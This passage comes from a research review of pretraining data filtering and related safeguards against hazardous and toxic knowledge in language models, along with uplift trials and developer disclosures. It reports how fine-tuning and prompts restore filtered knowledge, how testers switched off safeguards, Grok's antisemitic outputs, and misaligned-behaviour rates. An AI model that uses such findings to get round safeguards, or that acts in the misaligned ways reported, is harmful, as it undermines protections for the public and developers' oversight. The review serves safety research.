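The list catches a lot of harmless text, which makes it harder to tell which documents mattered. To help train the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model label about 75,000 web documents that the list had caught, and it labeled only 11% of them as containing proxy knowledge. If that sample is typical, such documents make up about 1% of the corpus, and the strong filter removed nearly eight other documents for each one. A less cautious classifier setting, which removed only documents rated more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge, removed 0.94% of the corpus. These are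 the best available estimates of how common proxy knowledge is on the web, and the truly hazardous share is presumably smaller.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with wrong facts, then mixed the results into the last part of training. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the trained model enough about how biologists write to help it guess answers.

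### Filtering and circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard they added to the unfiltered model after training to disrupt its processing of harmful text. The two methods did about equally well when nobody tampered with the parameters. Circuit breaking lowered scores more than filtering did on multiple-choice questions, but less on the cloze test.

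The methods differed much more after further training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which someone might do innocently, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this better than the others, and that earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

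Filtering doesn't help when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well with the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. A filtered assistant that can search the web may therefore still help with a dangerous topic, although anyone who can run the search could also read the results without the assistant.

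A company that keeps its model's parameters private could use this limit by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put the relevant abstract in the prompt.

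### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, August 2025, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with and one without the text that a classifier considered harmful. They report that filtering reduced performance on WMDP questions by 33%. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the larger figure comes from counting only the part above the 25% that a model would get by chance:

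(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so small errors in the accuracies have a large effect on the result. The researchers give a margin of 0.4 points for each accuracy. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, filtering could have removed anywhere from 25% to 41% of the model's advantage over chance. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of their model's advantage on the full set of WMDP biology questions. The two effects are therefore closer in relative terms than in raw points, where the falls were 2.9 and 12.9.

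Filtering caused no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. It did require a good classifier, and scores on artificial documents written to test the classifiers were a misleading guide to choosing one. On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples had 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried adding it as a second step after the small model. The resulting filter slightly raised the pretrained model's score on the weapons questions, which it was meant to lower. They suggest that real web pages differ from the artificial documents and that it is hard to define harmful content in a prompt.

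They did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous, and it misses short hazardous passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. A small classifier estimated from the surrounding text whether each token was medical. "Virus", for example, is medical in an article about influenza but not in one about computer security.

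The experiments tested two ways of handling the medical tokens. Loss masking, as in SLUNG, keeps the tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, and it replaces the tokens with a placeholder so that they never appear in the input.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If training the filtered model takes an amount C, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text with an amount C′, then

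compute slowdown = C / C′

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure probably relies on extrapolation, because it would correspond to an unfiltered model smaller than any the researchers trained. They increased training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size, and their smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used only about 900 times less compute than the largest. The figure describes how slowly a model learns medicine from the filtered corpus, not how much compute an attack would take. Someone with medical text could teach the model medicine with far less compute.

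Question-answering tests support the main result. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss outside medicine and biology. Token removal lowered biology scores slightly. The slowdown grew with model size, because larger unfiltered models learned more medicine while the filtered ones had little medical text to learn from.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that lacks medical knowledge is harder to train to refuse medical questions. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests. On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

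Their explanation is that refusing a whole missing subject only requires a model to detect unfamiliar words. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models in a further test could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to make it refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

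Filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford changed some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing more borderline tokens partly made up for a poor classifier but also removed more harmless text.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A different response to imperfect labels is to train on the hazardous text but store what it teaches in a part of the model that developers can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. Three rules governed training:

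- Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters.
- Some of the text labelled as other subjects passed through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the rest learned to work without them.
- The remaining text changed all the parameters as usual.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The resulting model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, and worse even than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. But it knew more about the last three subjects than that second model did. It needed about 5% more computing to reach the same level on general text.

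The method still works when labelling misses some documents, because similar text tends to change the same parameters. Once training on labelled biology articles has made the reserved part good at biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a separate experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, where the aim was to remove Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, and the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

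Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea by adding a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each subject's modules on or off after training, so a vaccine researcher could get the virology modules while the public gets none. Producing five such versions of the model by filtering the training data would take five training runs instead of one.

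Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the modules worked better than filtering. A model with a subject's module switched off predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. Even a perfect filter would not reduce this percentage to zero, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English.

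Roland and colleagues don't know how post-training would affect the separation. They also tested its durability with only about half a million tokens of further training per subject, which is a weak attack. Before releasing the model's weights, a developer would have to delete the modules, since anyone could otherwise switch them back on.

### What it takes to restore the knowledge

The clearest challenge to filtering as a lasting safeguard comes from protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of some open biological models already leave out viral data as a precaution. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and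 without viral proteins, then trained the filtered models further on the withheld proteins.

Filtering out viral proteins had more effect on larger models. The correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest model trained on unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 for models trained on filtered data. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

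But the further training restored nearly all of the lost performance. The largest model needed $47 to $79 of computing time to match the unfiltered one at predicting viral sequences. The cost was about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Each result comes from a single training run, and the tests measure skill at predicting proteins, not ability to cause harm.

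This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues' claim that filtered models resist 10,000 steps of training, but the two results are close in terms of cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those 10,000-step runs would cost about $50. They treat this as the price of undoing the filter, but O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted the attack, so a full reversal might cost more. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra. They claim that filtering lasts more than ten times as long as other safeguards, which can be true even if it is cheap to undo.

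The main disagreement is about how hard it is to get training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the bottleneck, and cite the $200,000 or more that WMDP cost. The text alone cost less, because that figure also covers the questions, but dangerous documents would presumably be harder to collect than proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody knows how the effort put into collecting such documents relates to how well training on them works. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of data out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but say that this may not hold for other kinds of model.

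If data is the bottleneck, controlling access to it could keep filtering effective for longer. In support of this, Maiwald and colleagues found that removing only some virus families from the training data made a 650-million-parameter model worse mostly at those families. The model had apparently learned each family from that family's own data, so someone without that data could not easily substitute related sequences.

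Studies of language models disagree widely about how much text is needed:

| Knowledge withheld | Model size | Measure of recovery | Further training on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Answering questions | Still resistant at 305 million tokens |
| Biology | 254 million | Predicting Wikipedia articles | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Medicine | 1 billion | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |

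The second row comes from Shilov and colleagues, who filtered documents as a comparison for their own method. The third comes from *DETER*, in which Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and found that 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to bring the filtered model level with an unfiltered one. That is about 16 papers of the average length of those that accompany WMDP, roughly 6,000 tokens each.

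Sixteen papers cannot contain most of what a model would learn from a fifth of a web corpus, so the result more likely reflects how the models were tested. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, but the test was to predict research papers. A few papers are enough to teach a filtered model how such papers are laid out and phrased, which improves its predictions even if it still lacks the facts. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model already knew the style of the articles, and it needed about two thirds as much biology text as the filter had removed. A filtered model may therefore start to write like a specialist long before it has a specialist's knowledge, and question-answering tests should measure that knowledge better than prediction tests do.

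Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make the effect of filtering last longer. At regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to predict some of the removed medical documents worse. At 1 billion parameters, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it needed only 3 times as many, so the benefit seems to grow with model size. The method did some damage to the model's performance on biology but very little to its performance on general text. On medical questions, however, its advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

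Unlearning was less durable than filtering in the experiments that compared them directly. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU recovered after 13 million tokens, about a seventh as many as the filtered models needed. Rathi and Radford found that document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and token removal took 13 times as many.

### Knowledge and propensities

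Filtering biology out of the training data seems to leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, while the experiments on toxic text found that filtering could make an assistant harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because models learn knowledge and propensities differently. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a model that never sees the relevant documents cannot reconstruct it. A propensity, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, requires no particular facts, so a model can pick it up from many sources or a few examples.

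The weaknesses of filtered models fit this idea. A prompt can restore a missing fact only by stating it, as the tests with abstracts did, so an attacker must already have each fact. But a few examples of harmful answers were enough to make the filtered *Safety Pretraining* models comply with other harmful requests. Presumably, further training can also teach a model to comply with a small set of examples, but can restore thousands of missing facts only if the training text contains them.

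Differences between the models weaken the direct comparison of biology and compliance. O'Brien and colleagues tested biology on models with 6.9 billion parameters and compliance on models with 1.7 billion, which another team had trained on different data with a different filter. They caution that the results for the smaller models may not hold for large ones. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would remove both kinds of text from one corpus, train models of one size, and compare how much further training it takes to restore each.

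Filtering can also change a model's propensities. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter cut a base model's toxicity on harmless prompts by more than half. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a similar effect for misaligned behaviour, in which a model chooses actions its developers would not want. Models trained without text about AI behaved this way less often than models trained on ordinary data. When artificial documents about badly behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training text, the rate rose from 45% to 51% on one set of questions. Documents about well-behaved systems lowered it from 45% to 9%, a much larger effect than filtering had. Adding text may therefore affect propensities more than removing it, as *Safety Pretraining* also found for refusals.

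The part of the hypothesis about a small number of documents also needs qualifying, because filtering worked in the experiments on medicine even though medical text made up a substantial share of the corpora. Whether a classifier can find the text seems to matter more, and the specialist vocabulary of medicine and virology makes such text easier to find.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) disputes that the hypothesis holds for knowledge. It argues that a model needs knowledge of a hazardous subject to refuse the right questions about it, and reports that refusals became more precise as models retained more of the subject. The method keeps hazardous sentences in the data but puts a special marker before them during continued pretraining, and trains the model to refuse what follows the marker. Across five models, it balanced safety and usefulness better than the alternatives tested, and kept 93% of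 the ordinary assistants' score on MMLU, the general exam.

This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it was not trained on. Their models had to refuse all medical questions, which requires only a rough ability to recognize unfamiliar material. An assistant for virologists would have to answer most questions about viruses and refuse a few, which probably requires knowledge of the subject. But a model that has the knowledge can also stop refusing, so marking text looks better suited to models whose parameters stay private than to open-weight ones.

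Filtering had more effect on larger models in three of these studies, by Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt. Among the models in these experiments whose size the researchers disclose, the largest has 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have.

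## Deployed models, trials with people, and what developers disclose

Most people use a language model through a company's product, where post-training, hidden instructions and separate classifiers affect what they see. In ordinary use, these assistants seldom write toxic or openly biased text. Many open-weight models answer hazardous biology questions, but the largest public laboratory trial with novices found little benefit from a model's help.

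### Toxicity and bias in ordinary use

WildChat, a 2024 collection of about a million conversations, is one of the largest public records of real use. It comes from people who shared their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Two classifiers together flagged about 10% of the users' messages and between 6% and 7% of the chatbot's replies as toxic. These figures probably overstate what a typical user encounters, because the service didn't require an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to make requests anonymously, and because the classifiers also flag sexual writing that the user asked for. The replies were less toxic overall than the messages, whereas base models tend to match the tone of their prompts.

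Bias is hard to see in a single conversation, so in a 2024 study, researchers at OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests when only the user's name changed, between typically male and typically female names. The differences reflected a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% for older models on some tasks. Reinforcement learning had reduced the problem. Even a rate of 0.1% amounts to a thousand cases per million conversations, and the method doesn't detect prejudice that names don't trigger, such as the covert bias against African American English that remains after post-training.

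In 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT is biased when politics comes up.

Developers also test assistants with harmful requests. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its open-weight model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

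During post-training, reinforcement learning made the safety-trained copy of Beam 8.3% more likely to refuse harmful requests but 10.5% less likely to answer harmless ones. When Reflection merged that copy with a more capable one, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless requests rose by 9.9%. Both copies came from the same pretrained model, so their pretraining data can't explain these changes.

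### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later and blamed an update to the software around the model, not the model itself. The company said the update was live for about 16 hours and contained old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people.

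If xAI's account is right, the same parameters produced ordinary answers before the update and antisemitic ones while it was in effect, so the instructions determined when the abuse appeared. But they can't have supplied all of its content. The instructions that xAI published don't mention MechaHitler, a villain from a 1992 video game, so Grok must have learned the name in training or picked it up from the posts and web pages it was reading. Models also learn to copy tone in pretraining, and the instruction to match a post's tone encouraged this.

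Training data therefore probably made the posts possible, and the instructions and users' own posts triggered them. It is less clear which training data mattered. A model trained only on history books, novels and news reports about antisemitism might produce the same abuse. To find out, researchers would have to give the same instructions to a version of Grok trained without extremist text, and no such version is public. xAI also had a commercial reason to blame a temporary update instead of its model, and outsiders cannot check its explanation against the training data.

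### Requests for hazardous help

Reflection ran BioTIER, the test of refusals in biology, on Beam and 12 other open models. The test includes 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten models refused 35.9% or fewer. The test counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even a wrong one, so these figures don't measure how useful the answers would be.

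Commercial models have more layers of protection, and outside testers can sometimes switch them off one at a time. SecureBio, which helped create the virology and pathogen tests, examined several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model was highly capable in biology, but every version with the full production safeguards refused to help with a task about evading DNA order screening.

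An early version without the separate biology classifiers rarely refused this task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. The assessment took less than three weeks, far too little time to pretrain a large model again, so OpenAI must have changed the model's behaviour by other means. The finished product's refusals therefore do not show whether its training data contained the relevant biology.

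Refusals in cyber security have also improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts for repeated misuse, so this estimate is rough.

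These protections matter less once an open-weight model has similar abilities, because its users can try to train the refusals away. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Trials that compare people with and without a model

The danger of a model's hazardous knowledge depends on how much the model helps someone who couldn't otherwise do the work. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by comparing a group given a model with a group given only the internet. Many earlier trials had about ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

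| Trial | People | Groups compared | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Models and internet, or internet only | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Models, or internet only | Written and computer tasks of up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 | Beam, or the open model Kimi K3 | A written plan in five hours | 17 of the 20 scored zero |

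Hong and colleagues chose laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The group with models could use the leading mid-2025 systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

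Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a large benefit. The true success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of to 2.6 times the rate without them.

The group with models would have needed about 13 completions for a statistically significant benefit. In cell culture, however, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit.

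The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. METR (2026) notes, however, that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A model can evidently contain expert knowledge that beginners fail to extract or can't apply by hand. The trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it may understate what current ones can do.

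Novices gained much more on written and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

Part of the fourfold gain may come from the scoring, because three of the eight tests give no credit for partly correct answers. On questions with six statements, raising accuracy on each statement from 60% to 76% would quadruple the score. Still, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that models may help substantially more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

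In Reflection's trial, people without a scientific education tried to plan the reconstruction of a historic influenza virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Everyone used a model, so the trial can't measure how much either model helps beyond what people could do with the internet alone. The results suggest that most novices would make almost no progress with either model in five hours.

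### How developers rate the risk

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, which set stricter safeguards than it had used before. According to *LLM Novice Uplift*, the company applied them partly because its own trials had found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons.

OpenAI rates capabilities as High or Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cyber security and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High for cyber security. A model is Critical for cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal.

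Reflection rates Beam as Limited for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. The rating means that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models, but Beam may still have hazardous knowledge. It had the highest score of the 13 open models on a test of practical work with dangerous pathogens. Because the rating depends on a comparison with other models, a series of models could each add a little risk and all receive the lowest rating.

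These ratings describe a finished model, in some cases together with its safeguards and the models already available, so none of them measures the effect of pretraining data.

### Hazardous ability without a text to recall

Recent cyber tests make it harder to trace a model's hazardous abilities to particular training documents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built the network for the test, so no training document could have described a route through it.

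In AISI's simulated cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

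Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the hardest group.

The models still needed information about how networks, operating systems and common attacks work, but they could learn much of this from ordinary manuals and code, which developers want in the corpus. Post-training probably contributes much too. Reflection had Beam generate over 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning, and its abilities were still improving at the end. A developer could therefore remove every hacking guide from the corpus and still produce a model that can devise its own attacks.

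The evidence is more mixed in biology. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that all the AI agents they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based tasks. The agents did best where published knowledge and well-documented procedures were enough, and less well on a task that required new reasoning. Developers have begun to test for such reasoning directly. In one OpenAI test, described by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, so it can't simply recall the answers.

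### What developers say they filter

OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, reusing filters from GPT-4o. It did not publish the filtering criteria in usable detail, the amount of text removed or a comparison with an unfiltered model. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss further, as an attacker might, and reported that the result stayed below its High threshold. This tested the whole model, not the effect of filtering, and a version trained on unfiltered data might also have stayed below the threshold.

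Google's account of Gemma 3, an open-weight family from the same year, describes filters for unsafe text, child sexual abuse material and personal data, but it also omits amounts and measured effects. Reflection gives no thresholds or quantities for Beam's safety filters either.

The newest commercial models come with long safety reports that devote little space to data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 28 pages on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning but only about one on data and training, which leaves little room for filtering criteria or experiments.

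The most informative disclosures come from Olmo 3's developers, who published the number of documents left after each stage of filtering, and from Anthropic, which measured the effect of its weapons filter on research models. If a developer published both kinds of information about a deployed model, outsiders could judge how much its filter achieved.

### Disclosure rules and secret corpora

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement took effect for new models in August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers list their main data sources, including the most heavily used web domains, and give a general description of their measures against illegal content. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026,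 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets and of any cleaning or processing. Neither rule requires developers to release the text or report how much toxic, biased or hazardous material it contains. Much hateful text and most hazardous science are legal, so a developer could describe its measures against illegal content without mentioning either kind of material.

When a model's training corpus is secret, several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions, while the best open model scored 78.2%. Beam's developers may have accidentally removed relevant chemistry text, included less of it because they concentrated on programming, or weakened the model's recall in post-training.

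Researchers with access to a version of a model without safeguards, as SecureBio had, can establish whether the model has hazardous knowledge that the public version doesn't reveal. They can't use that access to identify which documents the model learned from, or to establish whether it would have worked out the same answers from harmless ones. Answering those questions requires searching the training corpus and training comparison models on altered versions of it, which only the developer can do while the data stays private.
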